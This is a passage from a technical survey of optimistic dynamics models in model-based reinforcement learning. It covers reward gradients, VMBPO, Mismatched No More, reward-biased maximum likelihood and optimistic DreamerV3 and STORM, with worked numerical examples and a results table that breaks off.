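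MuZero's search normally favours actions to which its policy network assigns high probability. When He and colleagues removed this preference, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but much less well than planning with the true dynamics. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced MuZero's value network with random play inside the model, so they did not test the complete agent. The policy network seems to keep the search in areas where the model is reliable.

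He et al. measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so their results don't show whether MuZero's models are optimistic. The results do show that a planner can still exploit a model trained on value, because the planner can search among policies that the model values incorrectly.

### The reward gradient

A more direct way to make a model optimistic is to train it to predict a higher return. Let φ be the model's parameters and θ the policy's, and assume that the reward function is known. The probability of an imagined trajectory τ is

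P(τ) = μ(s₀) Πₜ πθ(aₜ|sₜ) pφ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ),

where μ is the distribution of starting states. If R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward, then J(p, π) is the sum of P(τ)R(τ) over all trajectories. Changing φ changes only the probabilities, so the gradient is the sum of R(τ)∇φP(τ).

The log-derivative trick replaces ∇φP(τ) with P(τ)∇φ log P(τ), which is the same thing by the chain rule. This turns the sum back into an average over imagined trajectories. The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, in which only the transition terms contain φ. The result is

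∇φ J(p, π) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇φ log pφ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ].

The same steps for θ give the policy gradient, a standard way to train a policy:

∇θ J(p, π) = E[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ|sₜ) ].

The policy gradient makes actions more probable if they tend to occur in trajectories with high returns. As Mete and colleagues point out, the reward gradient does the same for next states. It treats the model as if it chose the next state the way a policy chooses an action. In H-UCRL the planner can also choose outcomes, but only within the limits of the model's uncertainty. The reward gradient has no such limit. It also averages only over imagined trajectories, so it provides no evidence about how the environment behaves. If the reward function is learned too and φ includes its parameters, the gradient has an extra term that simply raises the predicted rewards.

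Suppose a coin pays 1 when it lands heads, and half of the observed tosses were heads. The model has one parameter, the log-odds ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the modelled probability of heads. The table shows how strongly each type of training pushes the log-odds up or down when q is too low and when it is too high.

| Training aims to | Push at q = 0.3 | Push at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the observed tosses (average log-likelihood) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
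| Reduce the squared error in value | +0.084 | −0.084 |
| Raise the predicted return | +0.21 | +0.21 |

Fitting the tosses and correcting the value both move q back towards 0.5. The reward gradient, q(1 − q), is positive for every q between 0 and 1, so it always pushes q up. If training adds the predicted return to the average log-likelihood with a weight of 0.5, q settles at about 0.62. Fitting the data limits this optimism, but by the same amount after ten tosses as after ten thousand. The reward gradient therefore meets the definition of self-serving optimism, while the other two mechanisms do not.

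Reward can also enter the model's training through human judgements. In *RENEW*, people compare two imagined trajectories, and training makes the preferred one more probable under the model. In one example, the first trajectory reaches the goal in 7 steps and the second in 3, by passing through a wall. A person asked which is more realistic should choose the first, but a person asked which does better at the task may choose the second, and the model would then learn that walls are passable.

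### What a stop-gradient blocks

Some methods apply the reward gradient to the model on purpose, but it can also reach a model by accident. Many agents improve their policy by differentiating the predicted return through the model. The reward depends on the imagined state, which depends on both the model and the policy's previous action, so the chain rule can give a derivative for the model's parameters as well as the policy's. If the program updates every parameter that has a derivative, the model will drift towards predicting higher returns.

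A stop-gradient, which leaves a number unchanged but treats it as a constant in differentiation, prevents this. For example, let the predicted return be φθ, with φ = 2 and θ = 3. The return is 6, and its derivatives are 2 with respect to θ and 3 with respect to φ. A stop-gradient on φ leaves the return and the derivative for θ unchanged but makes the derivative for φ 0. Training can then raise the return only by changing θ, the policy's parameter.

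The stop-gradient has to apply to the model's parameters, not to the imagined states, because the policy's gradient passes through those states. Updating only the policy's parameters in this step has the same effect. In standard world models such as Dreamer, the dynamics model learns only from stored real data, so predicted return does not directly influence it.

None of this prevents model exploitation. The controller in the Doom experiment learned by an evolutionary method, which tries many variations and favours those with the highest scores. This method sends no gradient through the model, yet the controller still found the model's errors.

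Freezing one component at a time can help tell the mechanisms apart. If the model is frozen and the gap between predicted and true return grows as the policy improves, the policy is exploiting errors that were already there. In a related test, Kieto took a policy that won 53% of its real games and trained it for 40 more updates inside frozen models. Its win rate was 49% after training in the early model, a drop small enough to be chance, and 58% after training in a model retrained on the policy's games. If the policy is frozen instead, further training on real data should bring the model's predictions for that policy closer to the truth. If the model is trained with a reward gradient, the predicted return can keep rising even though neither the policy nor the environment has changed.

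## Training the model and the policy for the same return

A model that predicts well can still produce a poor policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites experiments on the Half-Cheetah task in which the correlation between a model's likelihood and the reward its policy earned was as low as 0.07. The experimenters could also alter a model so that it fitted equally well but its policy earned half the return. Two methods, VMBPO and Mismatched No More, try to address this mismatch by training the model and the policy to maximise the same quantity. Reward then influences the model directly, but the shared quantity also includes a penalty for departing from the real dynamics.

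### Treating success as evidence

Both methods build on control as inference. In this approach, the planner assumes that everything went well and works out which actions would explain it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a variable Oₜ to each step, which is 1 if the step was "optimal", with probability

P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp( r(sₜ,aₜ) ).

Probabilities can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative, but subtracting a constant from all of them takes care of that. Nobody ever observes Oₜ. The planner treats every Oₜ as if it had turned out to be 1 and applies Bayes' rule. If P⋆(τ) is the probability of a trajectory τ in the real environment, the result is

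P(τ | every Oₜ = 1) ∝ P⋆(τ) · exp( Σₜ r(sₜ,aₜ) ).

This makes sense in a deterministic environment, where each sequence of actions leads to exactly one trajectory and the most rewarding trajectory becomes the most probable.

When transitions are random, assuming success changes the inferred probabilities of the next states as well as those of the actions. Similarly, someone who hears that a gambler came home rich should conclude that the gambler probably placed bets and that the bets probably won. According to *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026), the inference favors trajectories in which random transitions happen to reach the goal, even if the agent has little control over them.

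The effect on planning can be drastic. Levine shows that exact inference replaces the average value of the next state with

log E[ exp V(s') ],

where the expectation still uses the true dynamics. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with a probability of 1%, and otherwise to a state worth 0. The true average is 0.1, but the formula gives 5.4, so the agent would choose this gamble over a certain 5. In the inferred dynamics, the 1% chance has become 99.6%.

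Levine describes the resulting agent as one that assumes it can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for each departure from the true ones. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the calculation resembles conventional risk-seeking control but doesn't match it exactly.

Levine's remedy fixes the inferred transitions to the true ones and infers only the policy, which restores the plain average return as the objective. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by inferring which policy is best instead of which trajectory occurred. It needs no optimality variables and still evaluates each policy by its expected return. VMBPO and *Mismatched No More* instead learn dynamics that can be biased toward success.

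### VMBPO and its taste for variance

Chow, Ryu and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Model-based Policy Optimization*, introduced VMBPO, which trains a model p and a policy π to maximise

E[ Σₜ ηr(sₜ,aₜ) − log( π(aₜ|sₜ) / π₀(aₜ|sₜ) ) − log( p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) / p⋆(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ) ].

The average runs over trajectories that the model and the policy generate together, and η sets the weight of reward. The middle term charges the policy for departing from a baseline policy π₀, which the algorithm updates after each round. The last term charges the model for departing from the environment. For given values V, the best model is

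p(s'|s,a) ∝ p⋆(s'|s,a) · exp V(s').

Suppose a fair coin gives a reward of 3 for heads and 1 for tails, and η is 1. The true average reward is 2. The best model multiplies the probability of heads by e³ and that of tails by e, then rescales them. This gives heads a probability of 0.88 and raises the predicted average reward to 2.76. The penalty for departing from the true probabilities averages 0.33, which lowers the objective to 2.43 and so removes less than half of the overestimate.

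The agent doesn't know p⋆, so Chow and colleagues fit the model to recorded transitions and give more weight to those that led to valuable states. With the coin, each recorded head counts 1.76 times and each tail 0.24 times. More tosses make the estimated probability of heads more precise, but it approaches 0.88.

Chow and colleagues present their objective as a lower bound, while Eysenbach and colleagues criticise it as an upper bound. Both are right, because they compare it with different quantities. The objective is a lower bound on log E[exp(ηR)], where R is the total reward, and it reaches that value when the model and the policy are optimal for it. But log E[exp(ηR)] is itself at least η times the expected return. Dividing it by η gives approximately

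expected return + (η/2) × variance of the return.

An agent that maximises this objective may choose a lower average return with more variance. In the coin example, it would turn down a guaranteed 2.2.

Chow and colleagues tested VMBPO on a pendulum and five simulated robot tasks, comparing it with several methods, including MBPO, which trains its model only to predict. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, VMBPO's average return was 2,695 and MBPO's was 2,203, with standard deviations of about 900 for both. On Walker2D the averages were almost the same, 3,592 and 3,575, and on Half-Cheetah another model-based method, PETS, did best. Using more imagined data generally sped up learning, except early on, when the model was still inaccurate. These results are weak evidence about the effect of the preference for variance. Eysenbach and colleagues describe Half-Cheetah, for example, as deterministic,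 so an ideal model of it would have no lucky outcomes to make more likely.

### A lower bound on the true return

Mismatched No More, or MnM, makes the probability of success proportional to a trajectory's return R(τ) instead of its exponential. All rewards must therefore be positive. Let P⋆(τ) be the probability of a trajectory when policy π acts in the real environment, and P(τ) its probability when π acts in the model. Then

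log J(p⋆, π) = log Σ P⋆(τ) R(τ)

= log Σ P(τ) · R(τ) P⋆(τ)/P(τ)

≥ Σ P(τ) [ log R(τ) + log( P⋆(τ)/P(τ) ) ],

where the sums run over all trajectories. The first line is the definition of the expected return. The second multiplies and divides by P(τ), which turns the sum into an average over imagined trajectories. The third uses Jensen's inequality: the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

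The starting state and the policy contribute the same factors to P⋆ and P, so these cancel. What remains is

log( P⋆(τ)/P(τ) ) = Σₜ log( p⋆(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) / p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) ),

which is negative for transitions that are less likely in reality than in the model. The inequality holds for any policy and any model, however bad. If the last line is high, the policy's true return must be high too. The ordinary predicted return J(p, π) gives no such assurance, as the agent that planned to walk through a wall found out.

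Jensen's inequality becomes an equality when the quantity inside the average is the same for every trajectory. This requires R(τ)P⋆(τ)/P(τ) to be constant, so the best model is

P(τ) = P⋆(τ) R(τ) / J(p⋆, π).

It weights each trajectory's probability by its return. For the coin, where heads and tails each have a true probability of 0.5, the weighted probabilities are 0.75 for heads and 0.25 for tails.

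| Modelled probability of heads | Predicted payment | Payment guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 2.0 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 (the best model) | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.86 |

The last column gives the bound after undoing the logarithm. The bound is only 1.73 with an accurate model and the full 2 with the optimistic one. Exaggerating further weakens the bound again.

Even with unlimited data, when the agent would know that the coin is fair, the best model would still give heads a probability of 0.75. Unlike UCRL2, which is optimistic about what the agent doesn't know, MnM's model is optimistic about how random events will turn out. In a deterministic environment, the best model is the true one, because any next state other than the real one has a true probability of 0, and a model that gave it any probability would incur an infinite penalty.

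### How an optimistic model can avoid overestimating

Eysenbach and colleagues explain that a model biased toward high returns can still produce a lower bound on the return because the policy is also penalized for transitions that are unlikely under the real dynamics. With the original reward alone, the model would overestimate the return.

In the coin example, heads pays 3, but the model gives it 1.5 times its true probability, so the correction reduces its contribution to log(3 × 0.5/0.75) = log 2. Tails pays 1, but the model gives it half its true probability, so its contribution rises to log(1 × 0.5/0.25) = log 2. Both outcomes then contribute the log of the true average payoff, 2.

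Statisticians use a similar method called importance sampling, in which they sample the outcomes that matter most more often, then reweight the results to remove the bias. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, notes that one can interpret the learned model this way. On that reading, the 0.75 is a choice to imagine some outcomes more often, and it does no harm as long as the agent also reweights the results.

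In practice, MnM uses a simpler bound that works one step at a time. If γ is the discount factor, the reward for each transition becomes

(1 − γ) log r(s,a) + log( p⋆(s'|s,a) / p(s'|s,a) ) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

To derive the bound, Eysenbach and colleagues treat discounting as a 1 − γ chance that the episode ends at each step, and count only the reward at the end. They then have to apply Jensen's inequality a second time, to the average over possible episode lengths, which loosens the bound.

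A looser bound can rank policies wrongly even when the model is perfect. Suppose one route gives rewards of 1 and 9 in alternate steps, and another gives a reward of 4 every step. The alternating route is better, with an average reward of 5. But when γ is close to 1, its average log reward is the same as that of a constant reward of √(1 × 9) = 3, so maximising the bound would favour the route that gives 4.

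The paper states its formula for the best model under the simpler bound, but the proof in its appendix is for a more complicated bound, in which the algorithm also learns how to discount. The more complicated bound is exact at its optimum, but its best model may have to depend on the whole history, and Eysenbach and colleagues had no algorithm for maximising it. Under the simpler bound, the best model multiplies each transition probability by exp(γV(s')), where V is the value under the modified reward. This still makes transitions to valuable states more likely, but not in exact proportion to the return of the whole trajectory.

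### Estimating the charge with a classifier

The agent can't compute the charge directly, because it depends on p⋆. MnM estimates the charge with a classifier, a network that learns to distinguish recorded transitions from model-generated ones. Each comparison uses the same state and action, and the classifier outputs a probability C that the next state is real. With equal numbers of both kinds, an ideal classifier would output p⋆/(p⋆ + p), so C/(1 − C) equals p⋆/p. When the model gives heads a probability of 0.75, the ideal output for heads is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4, and 0.4/0.6 is the required ratio of 2/3.

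Training repeats these steps:

1. Generate transitions in the model and use the classifier to adjust their rewards.
2. Improve the policy and its value estimates on the adjusted rewards.
3. Update the classifier, and update the model to produce next states that the classifier takes for real and that have high value.
4. Occasionally collect new transitions in the real environment.

The model and classifier are trained against each other, much as in a generative adversarial network (GAN), where one network learns to produce convincing images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Unlike in a GAN, the model's training includes a value term, which pushes predictions toward higher value much as a reward gradient does, and the policy's reward includes a classifier term. The guarantee depends on the classifier. If the classifier fails to recognise an unrealistic transition, the penalty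 is too small and the objective may exceed the true return.

### Tests in small environments

Eysenbach and colleagues first tested MnM on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles. Half the time, the agent moved at random regardless of the action it chose. It received a reward of 10 at the goal and 0.001 at every other step. MnM solved this task faster than VMBPO and Q-learning, a standard model-free method, even though the researchers trained Q-learning with the exact dynamics. In MnM's model, the random movements tended to carry the agent toward the goal instead of being evenly distributed.

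This speed-up is different from the exploration UCRL2 achieves, because the competing method already had a perfect model and had nothing left to discover about the dynamics. More likely, imagined trajectories reached the goal more often, which gave the agent more chances to learn from the reward there. The researchers also calculated MnM's dynamics in this experiment from the true dynamics and the learned values, so the result doesn't show that a network could learn such a model from data.

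They then moved the goal to three other locations and trained new policies with the old, optimistic dynamics. On two of these tasks, learning was about as fast as with the true dynamics. On the third, which was difficult but similar to the original, only the agent with the optimistic dynamics succeeded. In this small set of tests, the bias toward the old goal did not slow the agent down on the new ones, though one might expect it to.

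A three-state problem showed how MnM and VMBPO differ. The state on the right gives slightly more reward than the one on the left, but wind blows the agent out of it half the time, so going left is better on average. MnM learned to go left, while VMBPO went right and got lower, more variable returns.

The classifier term helped in a deterministic 15 × 15 grid, where the model had to make the same predictions for every cell in a 3 × 3 block, although the obstacles were smaller than that. Near an obstacle, the model mixed blocked and open cells and predicted some chance of moving in directions that were blocked. With the classifier term, the policy avoided these places and reached the goal, but without it, the agent tried to go through a wall and failed. In the noisy 10 × 10 grid, removing the classifier term made little difference and may have helped slightly, whereas removing the logarithm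 of the reward made performance much worse.

Eysenbach and colleagues also calculated the objectives for a noisy grid and compared them with the true return. MnM's objective always stayed below the logarithm of the true expected return, as the theorem requires, while VMBPO's was too high. Because the model and the values depend on each other, MnM diverged unless the researchers averaged each new model and policy with the previous ones.

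### Dropping the charge in continuous control

For larger robot tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues removed the classifier term from the policy's reward after it significantly reduced performance in a preliminary drawer-opening experiment. They explain that the term is the opposite of an exploration bonus. An exploration bonus such as SOMBRL's adds reward where the model is uncertain, while MnM's classifier term subtracts reward where the model is wrong. A transition may look unrealistic because the model predicts better outcomes than the agent would really get, or because the agent has little experience there. The term discourages the policy from seeking the transition in both cases, and in the second it also keeps the agent from collecting data that would improve the model.

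In the resulting method, MnM-approx, the classifier still helps to train the model, but the policy maximises the original reward in the optimistic model. Eysenbach and colleagues say this combination overestimates the return. The lower bound no longer applies, and the model and the policy no longer share one objective. MnM-approx also drops the logarithm of the reward, so in an ideal version the model would multiply probabilities by the exponential of ordinary value, as VMBPO's does. For the coin, it would give heads a probability of 0.88 and predict a payment of 2.76, with no penalty to reduce that prediction.

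*A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a different result for DAM, another method that weights a model's training data by return. In simulated driving tasks where the same action could have several distinct outcomes, correcting the policy's objective for the model's bias was crucial. The benefit of this correction may well depend on how random the environment is.

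### Robots and a puck that moves by itself

MnM-approx did about as well as MBPO on Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, and better than the published results for VMBPO. It did better than MBPO on all four tasks with a robotic claw, where contact between objects makes the dynamics hard to predict, and better than the model-free method SAC on two of them. On one of the claw tasks, it beat a model trained with a value-aware loss and a model trained with more weight on data from valuable states.

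The comparison with MBPO doesn't isolate the effect of optimism. MnM-approx replaces ordinary prediction training with training against a classifier and adds the value term, so either change could explain the improvement. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that the claw results are better because the GAN-like model is more accurate.

They found visible optimism in the learned dynamics. In Pusher, the model showed the puck moving toward the robot's gripper before the arm had touched it. In Half-Cheetah, the model made the robot more likely to stay upright after tripping. Both tasks are deterministic, so an ideal version of MnM would have learned the true dynamics. The researchers explain that a neural network of limited size can't represent those dynamics exactly, so they look random. The value term can then favour the more rewarding possibilities. They suggest that the puck's movement may make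 exploration easier. That movement is also physically impossible, and more data alone might not remove it because the network's limits cause it.

On the drawer task, MnM-approx produced lower, steadier and more accurate value estimates than MBPO. The opposite might be expected, since MnM-approx trains its model for return and MBPO trains its model only to predict. MBPO's estimates became very large, perhaps because its policy was exploiting errors in the model. In two tasks, they tended to peak early in training and then fall. Training against the classifier may have removed more exploitable errors than the value term added, though the experiments did not test this directly.

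The design of MnM-approx also limits the influence of reward. The value term enters the model's training only after 200,000 batches, once the policy has had some time to learn, and it uses the lower of two value estimates. Imagined transitions start from states the agent has visited and last only one step; on the drawer task, longer imagined trajectories made performance worse. Training was not always stable. In two of five runs on the drawer task, the model seemed not to converge, but in the other three its prediction error was much lower than that of a model trained only to predict.

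### Sharing an objective without bending the dynamics

*Simplifying Model-based RL* (2022), a direct successor to MnM, shows that a shared objective doesn't have to produce an optimistic model. It introduces Aligned Latent Models (ALM), which trains an encoder, a model and a policy together. The encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, the model predicts the next list, and the policy chooses actions from the current one. All three maximise predicted reward while keeping errors in the predicted lists small, and the policy learns to stay where the model is accurate.

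MnM and ALM differ mainly in where the next state comes from. MnM's model generates it, so training can shift probability toward valuable states. In ALM's objective, the environment supplies the next observation and the model predicts its encoding. Reward can influence which features the encoder keeps, but it can't make a lucky outcome more frequent. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* concludes that ALM's model is probably less specific to the task than those of VMBPO and MnM. On five simulated robot tasks, ALM clearly beat SAC after 200,000 steps, a fifth of the usual training. ALM's value estimates were consistently too low.

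More recently, Mete and colleagues have returned to optimistic dynamics, with a reward term whose weight explicitly balances the model's accuracy against reward.

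## Adding a reward bonus to the likelihood

An agent can also make its model optimistic by adding a bonus for high achievable return to the criterion it uses to fit the data. The resulting criterion is usually called reward-biased likelihood. Training on it applies a reward gradient to the model, which by itself would produce self-serving optimism. But control theorists proved in 1982 that the bonus can lead the agent to an optimal policy if the bonus's weight changes in the right way as data accumulate.

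### Why a fitted model can understate the best return

An agent again chooses between a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.6 and a risky one that gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability q. The risky action has succeeded once in four tries, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of q, the value that makes these results most probable, is 0.25. An agent that trusts this estimate takes the safe action, receives exactly the 0.6 it expects, and never learns more about the risky one. If q is actually 0.8, the best return in the model stays at 0.6 per step, while the true best is 0.8.

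*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces the theory of this trap to the 1970s. In 1974, Mandl showed that an agent that keeps fitting a model and planning in it will find the true dynamics if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. Every action then provides evidence against the wrong models. The example fails this condition because a model with q = 0.25 and one with q = 0.8 make the same predictions for the safe action.

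Borkar and Varaiya worked out in 1979 what happens without Mandl's condition. The fitted model settles on some p∞, with a best policy π∞, such that

p∞(s'|s, π∞(s)) = p⋆(s'|s, π∞(s)) for all s and s'.

The model becomes accurate for the actions the agent takes, but its predictions for all other actions may remain wrong. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification because the agent identifies only the loop formed by the environment and its own policy.

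It follows that the remaining errors lean in one direction. Let V(p) again be the highest return that any policy can achieve in model p, measured here as average reward per step. Then

V(p∞) = J(p∞, π∞) = J(p⋆, π∞) ≤ V(p⋆).

The first equality holds because π∞ is the best policy in p∞, and the second because the model correctly predicts the results of π∞'s actions. The inequality holds because no policy can earn more in the real environment than the best policy there. So in the long run, a fitted model can understate the best return but can't overstate it. Kumar and Becker noticed this in 1982 and proposed a bias in the opposite direction.

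### The bonus and its two conditions

After t transitions, Kumar and Becker's agent chooses the model p that maximises

α(t) V(p) + (1/t) Σ log p(s'|s,a),

where the sum runs over the recorded transitions. It then follows the best policy in that model. In this averaged form, which Mete and colleagues use in their 2026 work on world models, the weight must satisfy two conditions:

α(t) → 0 and tα(t) → ∞.

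Multiplying the criterion by t makes these easier to interpret. The log-likelihood is then a plain sum over the whole record, and tα(t) is the total weight of the bonus against it. The total weight must grow without limit, but more slowly than the record itself. With α(t) = 1/√t, for instance, the total weight is √t. (Many papers skip the averaging and write α(t) for the total weight, so their α(t) has to grow.)

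In the example, one success in four tries favours q = 0.25 over q = 0.8 by 2.8 units of log-likelihood, or about 16 to 1. But the best return is 0.2 higher in the model with q = 0.8, so its bonus outweighs the data once the total weight exceeds 14 (0.2 × 14 = 2.8). If α(t) = 1/√t, the agent reaches that point just before step 200 and tries the risky action again. If q is really 0.8, the new results will then support the q = 0.8 model. Allowing q to take any value between 0 and 1 gives nearly the same threshold.

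The general argument for the second condition is similar. Suppose the agent has a finite list of candidate models that includes the true one. A false model may fit the data better than the true one by luck, but its advantage in log-likelihood stays bounded. If the false model also understates the best return, a growing total weight will eventually outweigh that advantage. The agent can't settle on such a model, so V(p∞) ≥ V(p⋆).

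*Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits* (Hung and Hsieh, 2022) explains the role of the first condition. As α(t) goes to zero, the bonus becomes negligible next to the likelihood, so closed-loop identification still holds and V(p∞) ≤ V(p⋆). The two inequalities together give V(p∞) = V(p⋆), and since V(p∞) equals J(p⋆, π∞), the agent's policy is optimal. The model may still be wrong about actions that this policy doesn't take. The convergence is also an average over time, so the agent may occasionally try a worse action, but in a shrinking share of steps.

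If the total weight stops growing, the agent can get stuck as before. With a cap of 10, the weight never reaches 14, and the agent loses 0.2 at every step by staying with the safe action.

If α(t) doesn't go to zero, the agent never stops exploring. Suppose q is really 0.5, so the safe action is better, and α stays at 0.1. As with a constant γ in Agarwal and Zhang's posterior, the bonus keeps growing while the agent avoids the risky action. The agent takes that action in about 12% of steps, however long it runs, and loses 0.1 each time on average. With α(t) = 1/√t, it takes the risky action about 115 times in the first 10,000 steps, and the share of steps with the risky action keeps falling.

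### A penalty instead of a confidence set

UCRL2 looks for the most favourable model within fixed limits around the estimate. Reward-biased likelihood has no fixed limits, but it penalises distance from the estimate. In the notation of UCRL2, with observed frequencies p̂ and counts N(s,a), the criterion multiplied by t is, apart from a constant,

tα(t) V(p) − Σ N(s,a) KL( p̂(·|s,a), p(·|s,a) ).

The sum runs over states and actions. KL(p̂, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p̂ log(p̂/p) over next states. It is zero when the two distributions are equal.

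The model that maximises this expression has the highest V of all models that fit the data at least as well as it does, because any such model with a higher V would have scored higher overall. It is therefore the optimistic choice from some confidence set. Mete and colleagues describe the two approaches as a constrained problem and its Lagrangian dual, which replaces the constraint with a weighted penalty.

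However, a confidence set can select a model that no weight selects. In the example, the chosen q jumps from 0.25 to 0.80 when the total weight passes 14, so no weight selects 0.65. A confidence set that widened gradually would select 0.65 at some point.

The penalty also adds up over all states and actions, whereas UCRL2 sets a separate limit for each. It therefore discourages the planner from pushing every estimate to its favourable extreme at once, which Osband and Van Roy identified as a weakness of separate intervals. However, this makes the search harder. In one equivalent version, Mete, Singh and colleagues score every deterministic policy and follow the highest-scoring one. With 20 states and 2 actions, there are already about a million policies to score.

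How far can the chosen model stray from the data? It must score at least as well as p̂ itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its V can be at most 1 higher, so its penalty can't exceed tα(t). A standard inequality then gives

|p(s'|s,a) − p̂(s'|s,a)| ≤ √( tα(t) / 2N(s,a) ),

a bound that Mete, Singh and colleagues prove. With a total weight of √t, the bound at step 10,000 is 0.5 for an action the agent has tried 200 times and 0.1 for one it has tried 5,000 times.

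This bound has the same form as UCRL2's, and it tightens with experience as long as α(t) goes to zero. If α stays constant, the total weight grows as fast as the record, so the bound for an action that the agent takes in half of all steps stays at √α, or about 0.32 when α is 0.1. By the definitions used here, the reward term is principled if its weight shrinks suitably and self-serving if its weight stays constant.

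### How much reward the agent loses on the way

Kumar and Becker's theorem concerns the long run and puts no limit on the losses before it. Mete, Singh and colleagues prove that in small environments the expected regret can grow as slowly as log T. They set the total weight to

a log( t^b S² A ), with b > 2 and a > S³A / (2 p_min g),

where p_min is the smallest transition probability above zero and g is again the gap in average reward between the best policy and the next best.

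These are strong requirements. The agent must know p_min and which transitions are impossible, and the designer needs some idea of g before the agent has learned anything. Every policy must also be able to reach every state from every other, whereas UCRL2 only needs some policy that can. With 6 states, 2 actions, and p_min and g both equal to 0.05, the constant a must exceed 86,400. The total weight at step one million would be about 2.8 million, and the bound on the model would exclude nothing for any action tried fewer than 1.4 million times. In simulations, their algorithm nonetheless had lower regret than UCRL2 and a form of posterior sampling.

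*Value-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Linear MDPs* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) covers environments where transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. It proves a regret bound of order d√T log T / (1 − γ)² for a total weight of √t, where γ is the discount factor. This agent also has to know p_min and which transitions are impossible. The proof assumes that the agent can find the exact maximum of the criterion, which may have many local maxima. In practice, the researchers search for the maximum with gradients.

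Hung and colleagues compared their method with UCLK, an optimistic algorithm that solves a separate optimisation problem for each state and action. With 15 states and 4 actions, their method took 42 seconds per step and UCLK at least 35 hours. The parameters it learned were also closer to the true ones than UCLK's over 2,500 steps. This is encouraging, but a comparison with UCLK doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses to the bonus, relative to an ordinary fit.

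Hung and Hsieh drop the assumption that the agent finds an exact maximum. Their agent uses gradient steps to train a neural network that predicts rewards, and its regret still grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors. But the proof applies to extremely wide networks, which behave almost like linear functions of their parameters. The agent also faces a separate choice at each step, so there are no dynamics to learn.

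### Maximize to Explore

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, prove a regret bound for much more general classes of models. Before each of K episodes, their algorithm, MEX, chooses the model that maximises

V(p) − ηL(p),

where L(p) is the negative log-likelihood of all the data so far and V(p) is now the return for one episode. The designer fixes η in advance, at a value proportional to 1/√K. Dividing the criterion by η shows that the bonus has a total weight proportional to √K in every episode. For 10,000 episodes, ignoring constants, that is 100. Spread over the record, it is 1 per episode after 100 episodes and 0.01 at the end. Kumar and Becker's conditions thus hold as the planned number of episodes grows, instead of as a single run continues.

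The proof shows why MEX can do without a confidence set. The model pₖ chosen for episode k scores at least as well as the true one, so

V(p⋆) − V(pₖ) ≤ η( L(p⋆) − L(pₖ) ).

The true model may fit slightly worse than pₖ by chance. But with high probability, the difference in brackets is at most a term of order log M minus a multiple of Eₖ, where M is the number of candidate models and Eₖ is the total squared error of pₖ on the past data. A model that fits badly can therefore be chosen only if it predicts enough extra reward to make up for the poor fit.

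The regret in the episode is the left-hand side plus the gap between what pₖ predicts for its policy and what that policy really earns. Liu and colleagues assume that past errors are informative about these gaps, much as in Agarwal and Zhang's decoupling condition. Up to constants and lower-order terms, the gaps over all episodes then add up to at most η times the sum of the Eₖ, plus d/η, where d measures how hard it is to generalise from one policy's data to another's. The errors cancel, which leaves a total regret of order

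ηK log M + d/η.

Choosing η = √(d / (K log M)) makes this of order √(dK log M). (These expressions leave out the length of an episode.)

Liu and colleagues say that MEX is not the Lagrangian dual of a confidence-set method, which seems to contradict Mete and colleagues. The disagreement is mostly about how to choose the weight η. A true Lagrangian method would recalculate η to match a particular confidence set as the data change, while MEX keeps it fixed. Each model MEX chooses is still the most favourable within some distance of the data, but that distance is not set to include the true model.

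For simulated robots, Liu and colleagues replace the exact search with gradient steps. They add a reward gradient, with a fixed weight of 0.001 or 0.0001, to the training of MBPO's model. Each imagined transition's influence depends on its advantage, which is how far the outcome exceeds what the agent expected on average from that state and action. This version did better than ordinary MBPO over five random seeds in tasks where a robot earns a reward only when it reaches a target speed. Since nothing else changed, the improvement can be attributed to the reward term more confidently than in the comparison of MnM-approx with MBPO.

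### Optimistic world models

Mete and colleagues apply the same idea to two agents that learn from images, DreamerV3 and STORM. Both keep their usual training on recorded data and gain an extra loss on imagined trajectories:

−α Σ Aₗ log p(sₗ₊₁|sₗ,aₗ) − c Σ H( p(·|sₗ,aₗ) ).

The sums run over imagined steps l. The advantage Aₗ is the return estimated from the imagined trajectory minus the value that the agent's critic, a network trained to predict returns, assigned to the state. Minimising the first term follows the reward gradient, with the advantage in place of the total return. The entropy H measures how spread out the model's prediction is, so the second term discourages the model from becoming certain of one favourable outcome.

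In Optimistic DreamerV3, each imagined state has a part computed from the history and a part drawn at random, and the loss adjusts the probabilities of the random part. The program also divides advantages by the typical range of recent returns, unless that range is below 1. This lets α stay at 0.0001 in every task, even though some games award thousands of points and others only a few. Optimistic STORM uses the same α with a transformer as its model. Neither agent estimates its uncertainty. Optimism lengthens training modestly, from 115 to 138 minutes for DreamerV3 and from 170 to 178 minutes for STORM on one Atari game.

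The main target is tasks with sparse rewards. The table gives mean scores, with medians in brackets.

| Task | Base agent | Ordinary version | Optimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Eye | DreamerV3 | 894 (100) | 1,676 (100) |
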